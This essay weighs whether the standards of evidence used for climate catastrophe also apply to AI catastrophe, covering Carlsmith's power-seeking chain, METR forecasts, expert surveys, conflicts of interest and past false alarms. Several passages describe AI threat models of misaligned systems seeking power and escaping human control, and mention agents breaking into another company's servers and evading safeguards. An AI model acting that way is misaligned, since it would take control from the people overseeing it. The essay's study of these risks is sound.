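This is a real test, and no model of AI catastrophe has passed one like it. But it covers only average temperature, over a few decades and about one degree of warming. A model that fits the tested range can still be wrong outside it. titotal gives the example of terrorism, where researchers have compiled records of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a clear mathematical pattern in the numbers of deaths. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. If the line on the graph bent very slightly downwards, the chance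 would be at least a thousand times smaller. Climate models deserve more trust outside the range of their data than a fitted curve like this one, because they contain physics and scientists can check them against past climates.

### From temperature to damage

Policy depends on what warming will do to people, and economists estimate this with integrated assessment models, which join a simple climate model to a model of the world economy. A formula called a damage function links the two by converting degrees of warming into lost income. The most famous of these models is William Nordhaus's DICE. In its 2016 version, the loss as a percentage of world income is 0.236 times the square of the warming in °C, which gives about 2% at 3 °C and 8.5% at 6 °C.

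Nobody has seen a modern economy at 6 °C, so the second figure comes from the shape of the curve. Another curve could match it closely up to 2 °C and predict ruin at 6 °C, and we have no data that would distinguish the two. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made this criticism in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), and answered the title's question with "very little". He argued that modellers more or less make up their damage functions and arbitrarily choose other important inputs, such as how much to value future people's income. He also complained that the models are almost no help in assessing the possibility of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the problem.

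Pindyck nevertheless wanted a tax on carbon. Instead of relying on elaborate models, he proposed asking which catastrophic outcomes are plausible and what probabilities a range of economists and climate scientists would accept for them. Those are subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject as a basis for AI policy. Someone who agrees with Pindyck on climate and with Narayanan and Kapoor on AI has to explain why expert judgement is good enough for climate policy but not for AI policy. One possible answer is that well-tested physics constrains part of the climate experts' judgement.

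Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, treated the lack of good models as a reason for more concern. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that limited data leave us with a fat tail for climate change, meaning that probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. If each further step towards disaster is ten times as bad as the last but a fifth as likely, each step adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the worst cases, about which we know least, dominate the total. Nordhaus replied that this result depends on special assumptions about the tail and about how much people will pay to avoid extreme losses.

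Narayanan and Kapoor compare similar reasoning about AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what we do. Someone who finds Weitzman persuasive on climate but dismisses the AI version as Pascal's wager is using two standards unless she can name a difference. The limits that past climates place on warming don't justify her dismissal, because they make the tail of extreme outcomes thinner for climate than for AI.

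### Carlsmith's chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith breaks the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Cowen dismissed the paper, but it is at least a model in the sense that readers can inspect and dispute each step.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks, at a feasible cost | 65% |
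| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still tempting to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

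The result is sensitive to small changes. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the total would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be just under 2%. Few people could tell by introspection whether their estimate for the third step is 40% or 50%. titotal does not object to this method but warns that multiplying more steps leaves more room for large errors to compound.

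titotal's example is Nate Silver's forecast in 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump an even chance of surviving each. He had probably not allowed enough for the connection between the stages. A candidate who survives the early ones is likely to be stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should go up. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which is the right form, but a reader filling in her own numbers can easily make Silver's mistake. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to stop them, that would be a sign that people were bad at stopping them, and the fifth probability should reflect it.

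A chain of this kind can also underestimate the total risk because it covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's 5%, for example, doesn't include the risk that a dictator uses obedient AI to seize power. One commenter on the forum post about Cowen's challenge thought such chains were a poor fit for AI because they require every step to happen.

The chain is untested as a whole, but some of its steps are easier to check than others. People can check forecasts about the first step within a few years. The fourth step has a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, and the incidents of 2026 fell very far short of it. Even the botnet that Dario Amodei warned of, with damage in the hundreds of billions, would not reach it. The last two steps can be checked in advance only by studying smaller losses of control and hoping that they resemble the large one.

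### Forecasts of what AI can do

The first step now has tested forecasts behind it, which it lacked when Cowen issued his challenge. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts that length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

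METR reported the seven-month doubling time in 2025, so anyone could use it as a forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, could complete tasks of about an hour. At that rate, the best systems would manage a little over three hours a year later. The best systems of February 2026 managed about twelve hours, so the forecast correctly predicted growth but greatly underestimated its speed.

Another forecast erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research and eventually escape human control. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The assessment was not independent, though its result was unfavorable to the forecasters. They did not grade the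 part of the scenario in which people lose control, because it is set after 2025.

METR's tasks are now too short for the best systems, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could conclude only that the system manages at least 16 hours. Climate scientists have never had this problem with thermometers. Until METR has longer tasks, nobody can use its measurements to tell whether the trend is continuing at the same speed.

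Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts, because AI milestones are neither unique nor rare and a forecaster can build a track record, but they worry about what the milestones mean. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. In their view, we can't even predict from exam results whether AI will replace workers. METR's tasks are closer to real work than exams are, but they still come with clear instructions and criteria for success, which many jobs lack.

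A trend is also a weaker basis for prediction than a theory. The climate models were built on an explanation of why temperatures would rise, so they could correctly predict warming after three decades without any. METR's curve shows how fast AI systems have improved but not why they should continue to, so it deserves less trust the further anyone extends it.

### How far the ground for doubt transfers

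The lack of a tested model applies to different parts of each case with different force.

| Part of the case | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the cause | Emissions: forecasts depend on policy and have often missed | Capability: a short record, with errors in both directions |
| Direct effect | Warming: five decades of mostly accurate projections | Disobedience: observed, but nobody can predict how often |
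| Large-scale harm | Models exist, but not tested at high temperatures | Scenarios and judgement |
| Catastrophe | No tested model | No tested model |

Cowen's contrast is fair if he compares global warming with AI catastrophe, and he has a real advantage on the second row even when the claims are better matched. But the contrast doesn't justify believing in climate collapse while dismissing AI catastrophe solely because nobody has tested a model of it. A good record of forecasting AI capability doesn't help much with the last row either. Even if the first two steps of Carlsmith's chain were certain, his 5% would rise to about 10%, and that estimate would still depend on steps that nobody has a record of forecasting.

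The gap may also be hard to close. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that climate forecasters can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, and then ask what cuts would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because a company that wants to sell a useful product already has to make it do what customers ask. Hausfather and colleagues could correct old climate projections for actual emissions. If researchers predicted a loss of control that never came, they would find it much harder to tell whether their theory was wrong or engineers had prevented it.

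Smaller predictions are easier to test. Before trying a new AI system against a set of safeguards, researchers could publish how often they expect the system to get past them, and why. If one theory kept predicting this correctly as systems improved, it would be the beginning of a tested model of control, though applying it to catastrophe would still be extrapolation. If a theory kept predicting escapes that didn't happen, Cowen could cite those failures, which would be better evidence for his doubts than the lack of a tested model.

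In the meantime, the lack of a model only weakens the support for estimates of AI risk, and isn't evidence that the risk is low. Cowen begins his column by assuring readers that AI is no more dangerous than other threats to humanity, such as supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war. titotal uses geological evidence to put the chance of the Yellowstone supervolcano erupting in the next 50 years at about 1 in 14,000. No tested model puts the risk from AI that low, so anyone confident of such a figure needs some other reason for it.

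## Do disagreement and self-interest among experts count against both claims?

Disagreement among experts is a good reason not to be confident of AI catastrophe, but it doesn't count against human-caused warming, because climate scientists hardly disagree about that. The studies that measured their agreement did not cover whether warming will end civilisation, however. Doubters of AI risk also complain that much of the work supporting it isn't peer reviewed and that the people giving the warnings stand to gain from them. Both complaints can be fair, but they affect less of the evidence than doubters often suppose.

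### What climate scientists agree about

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011. Of these, 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human causation. The figure was 97.2% when authors rated their own papers.

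An abstract that takes no position on human causation is usually not a sign of doubt, since few geologists stop to affirm that continents move. Doubters sometimes point to the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position, but counting or excluding such papers makes little difference to the result. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and set aside 282 that weren't about the climate itself. Only four of the remaining 2,718 rejected human causation, so 99.85% did not. Leaving out the papers that took no position gives 99.53%.

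Lynas and colleagues also searched specifically for sceptical papers. They wrote software to find words that had been common in earlier ones, such as "cosmic" and "rays", then read the 1,000 abstracts that scored highest and found 28 sceptical papers.

Some critics objected to the methods of the 2013 study. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) says the study doesn't test for systematic differences between raters or explain how they were kept independent. Yet the economist Richard Tol, a prominent critic, wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct". *24 errors*, a reply to Tol, quotes this remark and cites a survey of climate scientists and an analysis of their public statements, which both found 97% agreement.

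This agreement is about the second rung of the climate ladder, that humans are causing the warming. Raters counted any abstract that mentioned future emissions scenarios as an endorsement, whether its authors expected mild harm or disaster. As an example of rejecting human causation, the rating scale gives an abstract that finds little support in the temperature record for a "catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect". A scientist could write that and still believe that humans are warming the planet. Someone who cites the 97% figure as evidence that civilisation will collapse is therefore using it to support a claim that these studies did not rate.

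### What AI researchers disagree about

The best-known surveys of AI researchers include questions about catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those invited, had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%.

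Other respondents were asked more narrowly about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, though loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the comparison suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

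AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10%. About 10% of those invited responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a probability of at least 10%. If nobody who ignored the invitation would have given such an answer, the share among everyone invited would be about 5%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much a low response rate could skew the result. The climate authors' ratings of their own papers could be skewed in the same way, because those authors volunteered, but the ratings of abstracts did not depend on authors volunteering.

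In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a smaller group of domain experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, a factor of about 400,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel answers more specific questions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

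| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The two 10% figures refer to different events, so they don't show that the researchers and the panel agree. An AI takeover that left everyone alive would count only in the researchers' surveys, and a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity but left the rest in charge would count only for the panel.

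The panel's estimates suggest that some of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about the speed of progress, which people can check by 2030. But speed explains only a fivefold difference in the panel's medians for 2100. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave a probability of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

As with climate change, experts agree more about the smaller claims than about the largest one. In the 2023 survey, 82% thought that leading AI systems in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve goals. On the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the 2026 incidents as a serious warning but didn't estimate the probability that humans will lose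 control.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. In a December 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI progress were faster over the next five years, and another 34% said they would be most optimistic if it were slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

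### What an outsider should conclude

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania takes the spread of answers to mean that the field "can't agree on anything". He says a non-expert can usually trust a consensus, but AI experts don't have one. That is a relevant difference between AI catastrophe and human-caused warming, and the woman at dinner could cite it to defend believing only in warming.

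Disagreement among experts doesn't justify dismissing AI catastrophe. If three doctors put the chance that a lump is cancerous at 1%, 10% and 25%, their patient has learned that nobody is sure, and she would be foolish to conclude that the lump is harmless. Disagreement weakens the case for trusting any one expert, including one who says there is nothing to worry about. Someone who relies on expert opinion and puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million has sided with the most optimistic experts and needs a reason for choosing them.

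An expert may also forecast a low risk because they expect somebody to act to reduce it. One reader of Hanania suggested that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their optimism is not an argument against restrictions.

Anyone who cites expert disagreement as a reason to doubt AI catastrophe should also check what experts think about climate collapse. In their dispute, neither Kemp's group nor Burgess's showed that most climate scientists expect civilisation to end. A doubter who demands consensus about AI extinction therefore shouldn't accept climate collapse just because scientists agree about carbon dioxide.

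### The label "AI risk denial"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that many people who doubt AI risk resemble people who deny climate change. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", a definition he adapted from descriptions of climate change denial.

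He uses the label "denial" carefully, mainly for people who reject risks from existing AI systems. He says "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. But he also says that people often deny AI risk implicitly, by accepting the science but not acting on it. By that standard, someone who agreed with him about every danger but opposed a particular regulation could count as a denier.

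The label applies only if there is a consensus to deny. As evidence of one, Yampolskiy cites open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions and new research centres. These show broad support for work on AI safety, and 72% of the researchers in the December 2024 survey wanted more of it. But support for safety work doesn't imply agreement about the chance of catastrophe, and the surveys show that researchers disagree about that. Yampolskiy also quotes a 2009 panel of AI experts who doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

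At one point he refers to the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". People usually join that community because they already think AI is dangerous, and those who change their minds have less reason to stay. Its members would therefore mostly agree that AI is dangerous even if it weren't, so their agreement is weak evidence. Climate scientists choose their field too, but someone can study clouds or ocean currents without first believing that humans are warming the planet. Lynas and his colleagues also sampled papers by topic, so a sceptical paper about the climate had the same chance of selection as any other.

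Yampolskiy replies that AI researchers are the wrong experts to survey. Most of them study how to make AI work, and he compares them to experts on cement, who don't necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go. Some evidence supports this. Grace and her colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. Studying the arguments may have made them worry, but they may also have studied the arguments because they were already worried. To find out, someone could choose AI researchers at random, have them spend a few weeks on the best arguments from both sides, and see whether their estimates rose or fell.

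The right expert also depends on which part of the argument is in dispute. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares's suggestion that an AI could synthesise new life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told the same outlet that such an attempt would more likely fail, because the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right. Soares can answer that a far more intelligent system would solve those problems. But an AI safety researcher may be the one without the expertise to judge how hard it is to make a virus.

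Calling doubt "denial" also shifts attention from the doubter's reasons to the doubter's faults. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* objects on these grounds to calling doubts about AI progress "denialism", and describes the tactic as "poisoning the well". Its author also writes in favour of intelligent design in biology, so he may have personal reasons to dislike the word. Those reasons don't affect his argument, which readers can check without trusting him. Someone who says that AI systems never improve is denying plain facts, but showing her those facts is more useful than calling her a denialist.

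### Must a young claim meet an old claim's standard?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra accepts that there is no scientific consensus on AI catastrophe, but thinks it may be dangerous to wait for one. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she compares science to a court. A judge excludes rumours about where the defendant was, even though they carry some information. Scientists similarly insist on evidence strong enough to persuade people who began with very different opinions. This helps them reach conclusions that nearly everyone can accept, but makes them slower than an ideal reasoner.

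Her example is Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 made the first estimate of how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. By her reckoning, something like a consensus formed about eighty years later, and the first IPCC report came out fourteen years after that. (Her footnote for this history cites ChatGPT, but the dates of the estimate and the report are right.) We may not be able to wait that long with AI. In a randomized trial her colleagues ran, early 2025 AI tools seemed to make software developers slightly slower. By the time they tried to study the tools of late 2025, developers were dropping out or changing what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI.

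Cotra doesn't want to abandon the strict rules. She has more sympathy than most of her allies for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against basing policy on extinction probabilities, because she thinks looser standards would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful AI regulation. She hopes researchers can reach agreement on AI much faster than they did on climate change, since new systems keep giving them more to test.

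Arrhenius is a persuasive example partly because he turned out to be right. Many other bold predictions also lacked a consensus, and most people have forgotten the ones that failed. His case shows that a true claim can take decades to be accepted, but not how often claims that lack a consensus are true. He also had an advantage over people who predict AI catastrophe, because he could calculate from measurements of how the atmosphere absorbs heat.

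Whether to compare the claims on their current evidence or on the evidence each had at the same age depends on what we want to know. To decide what to believe today, we should use today's evidence. A reader in 1896 should have been much less sure of global warming than a reader in 2026, even though the claim was equally true in both years. So the woman at dinner can trust climate science more than AI forecasts without being unfair to the younger field.

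When she counts a lack of consensus against a claim, the claim's age matters. Suppose 90% of true claims and 95% of false ones still lack a consensus after twenty years. Learning that a twenty-year-old claim lacks one would then lower the odds that it is true by only about 5%. If only 20% of true claims still lack a consensus after a century, compared with 95% of false ones, learning that a century-old claim lacks one would cut its odds to about a fifth of what they were. These numbers are invented, but in general a lack of consensus is only weak evidence against a claim until enough time has passed that a true claim would probably have won experts over.

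The claim about AI is hard to date. Cowen counted about twenty years of serious discussion, but the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If we count from then, the claim is about three-quarters as old as the claim about global warming was when, in Cotra's view, scientists came to agree on it. The amount of research is probably a better measure than the number of years, and most research on AI risk is recent.

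Yoshua Bengio has also pointed out that climate change left decades to respond and that AI may not, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Yampolskiy more dramatically compares the sudden arrival of superintelligence to the Earth warming by 100 degrees in a week. If they are right, governments may have to act on weaker evidence than they had for climate change, though the shortage of time doesn't make that evidence any stronger.

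### What peer review can settle

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* started a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum by criticising the quality of arguments for AI risk. It objects to stories used in place of evidence, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, and to ad hoc predictive models. It compares these models to the budgets that city politicians write for railway projects, where supporters and opponents each adjust the assumptions until they get the figures they want. The post advises laypeople to be very sceptical of any predictive model without academic consensus behind it.

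One commenter applied this standard to the post itself, whose author had cited two blog posts, not an academic consensus, to show that the model in *AI 2027* is faulty. Another commenter applied it to peer review. Scientists have failed to replicate many published experiments, so if an argument needs rigorous evidence, the practice of peer review does too.

The author answered that reviewers remove the worst papers but don't reliably separate good evidence from bad. The author, who has worked as a reviewer, often cites unreviewed papers and knows that journals publish papers with serious errors. In the author's view, the real test of a study is the criticism it receives after publication.

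A lack of independent checking is a better reason for doubt than a lack of peer review, and it affects the two claims differently. The early temperature projections hold up well on this test because other scientists have spent decades checking them. METR's measurements of task length hold up less well, since the author knows of no other group that has repeated them with better methods. By the same test, an unreviewed study that later researchers confirm is more credible than a reviewed study that nobody has looked at since.

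A third participant said that the failed replications are a reason to check more, not an excuse to rely on blogs. Reviewers would probably have made the *AI 2027* forecasters state at the start that their conclusions rest on their own judgement. That would have helped readers, who often can't tell which numbers in a complicated forecast come from data and which are guesses.

But the reviewers of the survey by Grace and her colleagues could check only its sampling and statistics, not whether the researchers who guessed a 5% chance of extinction were right. The survey's main results were the same in the preprint and the later journal version. Kemp's group and Burgess's published opposing papers on climate collapse in the same journal, so a doubter who asks only for journal publication could end up accepting both.

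Much of the dispute was about evidence that is weaker than a rigorous study but stronger than a mere story. The author warned that if weak evidence counts, creationists can cite the existence of life as evidence for their view. The second commenter replied that limited evidence isn't the same as none, and that people have to decide under uncertainty all the time. Likelihood ratios partly support both positions. An observation with a ratio of 1 doesn't count as support, but a weak study can have a ratio a little above 1 and so count as slight support.

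Another participant pointed out that people who compare many uncertain estimates and act on the largest will tend to choose one that is too high. The likely error grows with the uncertainty, so people should shrink a very uncertain estimate before comparing it with a more reliable one. This is an equally good reason to discount home-made forecasts of extinction from AI and of climate collapse.

### Who gains from a warning?

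The argument from interests is that we shouldn't believe people who profit from what they tell us. Yampolskiy uses it against people who play down AI risk. Tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies rejected concerns about fossil fuels and the climate "despite knowing better". He thinks AI researchers and executives, whose careers and stock options depend on AI, have a similar conflict of interest.

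But some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that build it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls such probabilities the AI industry's favourite "statistic" and complains that they aren't backed by data and distract from what is really going on. The lack of data would be just as serious if Hubinger had nothing to gain, so his employer's interests are a separate reason for doubt.

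It isn't obvious whether those interests favor overstating or understating a risk. An oil company that denied global warming was protecting its sales, so an admission from one would have been unusually believable. An AI company that calls its own product deadly also seems to speak against its interest, but the warning may impress investors with the product's power, or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more of it in private than to the press. His account deserves some weight because he gave up his job, though he can only report what he heard.

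The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose 60% of company leaders would warn the public if AI were dangerous, and 20% would do so if it were safe. A leader's warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If warnings also attract money, perhaps 70% would give one if AI were dangerous and 50% if it were safe, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Suppose also that 95% of investors in AI would call it safe if it were safe, and 90% would do so even if it were dangerous. Their reassurance would barely change the odds. Someone who ignores the warnings because the speakers have a financial interest should ignore the reassurances for the same reason.

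Most people in this debate have interests at stake. Hanania tells readers that the experts can't agree, in an article that carries an advertisement from Mechanize, an AI company that is hiring engineers. One participant in the forum dispute argued that stories of doom help the effective altruism movement recruit people and direct its funding. Critics of climate science have long similarly accused researchers of exaggerating warming to win grants. A person who accepts the charge against AI safety researchers but rejects it for climate scientists needs to identify a relevant difference between the two groups, other than their own trust in climate scientists.

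However, self-interest affects the two claims differently. A motive undercuts only testimony, the part of the evidence that we accept on someone's word. If every climate scientist wanted a bigger grant, we would have reason to discount their opinions, but carbon dioxide would still absorb infrared radiation, and anyone with the right equipment could measure it. A motive would weaken Hubinger's figure of more than 10% much more, because that figure rests on his judgement.

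The evidence for AI risk also varies in how easily outsiders can check it. When OpenAI reports that its agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face can check the report against its own servers. When a company publishes figures about its internal use of AI, outsiders usually cannot check them, so any motive to exaggerate is a reason for doubt, even though the figures are measurements. If the company lets independent researchers repeat its tests, its motive no longer matters for those results.

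Ruling out self-interest doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and helped to invent modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, he said that nobody knows how to estimate that chance, so even a listener who is certain he is honest still has to decide how much weight to give his guess.

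## Do past false alarms count against both claims?

When nobody can calculate a danger directly, people often look at how earlier warnings turned out. The biologist Paul Ehrlich began his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill many people that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and the world's population has since more than doubled. Doubters of AI risk sometimes cite cases like his to argue that because people have often wrongly predicted disaster, those predicting an AI catastrophe are probably wrong too.

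Ehrlich is an awkward example for someone who doubts AI risk but believes in dangerous climate change. He was a scientist who warned that people were overburdening the Earth, and that warning is closer to climate science than to computer science. If his mistake counts against AI risk, it should count at least as much against climate change, unless the doubter can name a relevant difference.

### What one failed warning proves

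Scott Alexander wrote about this kind of argument in 2024, after reading an online thread which argued that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He usually answers that people have also feared things that did happen. He compares the argument to saying that AI is a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander tried to find a better argument behind the appeal to past false alarms. Perhaps people mean that new technologies rarely go wrong, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Perhaps they mean that the world has never ended, but those two warnings were about many people dying, not everyone, and disasters on that scale do happen, such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Monarchs feared that coffee houses would breed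 revolution, and Alexander points out that people organising in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

Alexander then applied the same scrutiny to his own side. Stuart Russell has argued for taking AI risk seriously by pointing out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it has the same form as the coffee argument. The reasoning is that experts may be wrong about superintelligence because an expert was once wrong to call something else impossible. The same reasoning would cast doubt on experts who say, correctly, that perpetual motion is impossible.

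Russell's story refutes anyone who is absolutely certain, because experts say so, that superintelligence can't exist, but few people are that certain. One example also doesn't have to make people less confident, just as hearing about a man who won the lottery doesn't have to make a woman less confident that she won't.

Alexander also considers whether the two stories work as reminders. The coffee story might remind people of other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, and the Rutherford story of people who said that heavy flying machines would never work. But there are also cases where people worried too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use the coffee story fairly, a doubter would have to show that false alarms outnumber true warnings that people ignored.

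How someone found an example also affects how strong it is as evidence. Alexander imagines a person arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If that person was looking for a Russian advantage, finding one is almost no evidence about who will win, since each side is bound to be better at something. Similarly, suppose we don't know whether 80% of warnings are false or only 20%. A past warning picked at random is four times as likely to be false if the rate is 80%. But someone who searches through a hundred warnings for a false one will almost certainly find one at either rate, so finding it has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

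A long, representative record of false alarms would be better evidence. *On AI Doom*, a Substack essay, grants that if every generation had expected the end of the world and had good arguments for it, we could reasonably attribute our own fears to human nature. It then asks whether earlier generations had such fears. Many of the usual examples don't show that they did, because nobody thought coffee or video games would kill everyone.

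### Two attempts at a count

Alexander says that nobody has counted the false alarms and ignored warnings, and that doing so may be impossible. But researchers have started to count them for health and the environment.

Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book of the same name by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University. Mazur used later research to judge the warnings in 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971, and found that 18 were valid and 13 were false. Edward Lawless had chosen the cases for a 1977 book, when many were still unresolved. Mazur's sample is fairer than most because Lawless couldn't have picked cases by how they would turn out.

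Mazur also looked for signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when the news wasn't already full of other scares. The amount of hype made no difference. The first sign favours the warning about global warming, which scientists predicted in the course of ordinary research. Warnings about AI have more mixed origins, including published experiments, open letters and statements by company executives. But a warning can be true without either sign. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist and at a time of other scares, and she was right about what DDT did to birds.

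In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which governments had supposedly overreacted to a danger. They found 88. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk wasn't real. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

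| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu case began when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over signs that the vaccine could cause a rare nerve disease. The pandemic never came. Even so, Hansen and Tickner think it isn't obvious that Ford was wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

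A warning can be reasonable even if the disaster doesn't happen. If forecasters give ten separate disasters a 10% chance each, we should expect about nine of them not to happen. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%. Someone who counts every disaster that didn't happen as a failed prediction is treating estimates like these as certainties.

Global warming is one of the 88 cases. Critics of regulation had called it a false alarm in books from 1994 and 1995, and other writers had said the same about the risk of lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner classed both risks as real, along with damage to the ozone layer. Lists of false alarms can therefore include dangers that later evidence confirms.

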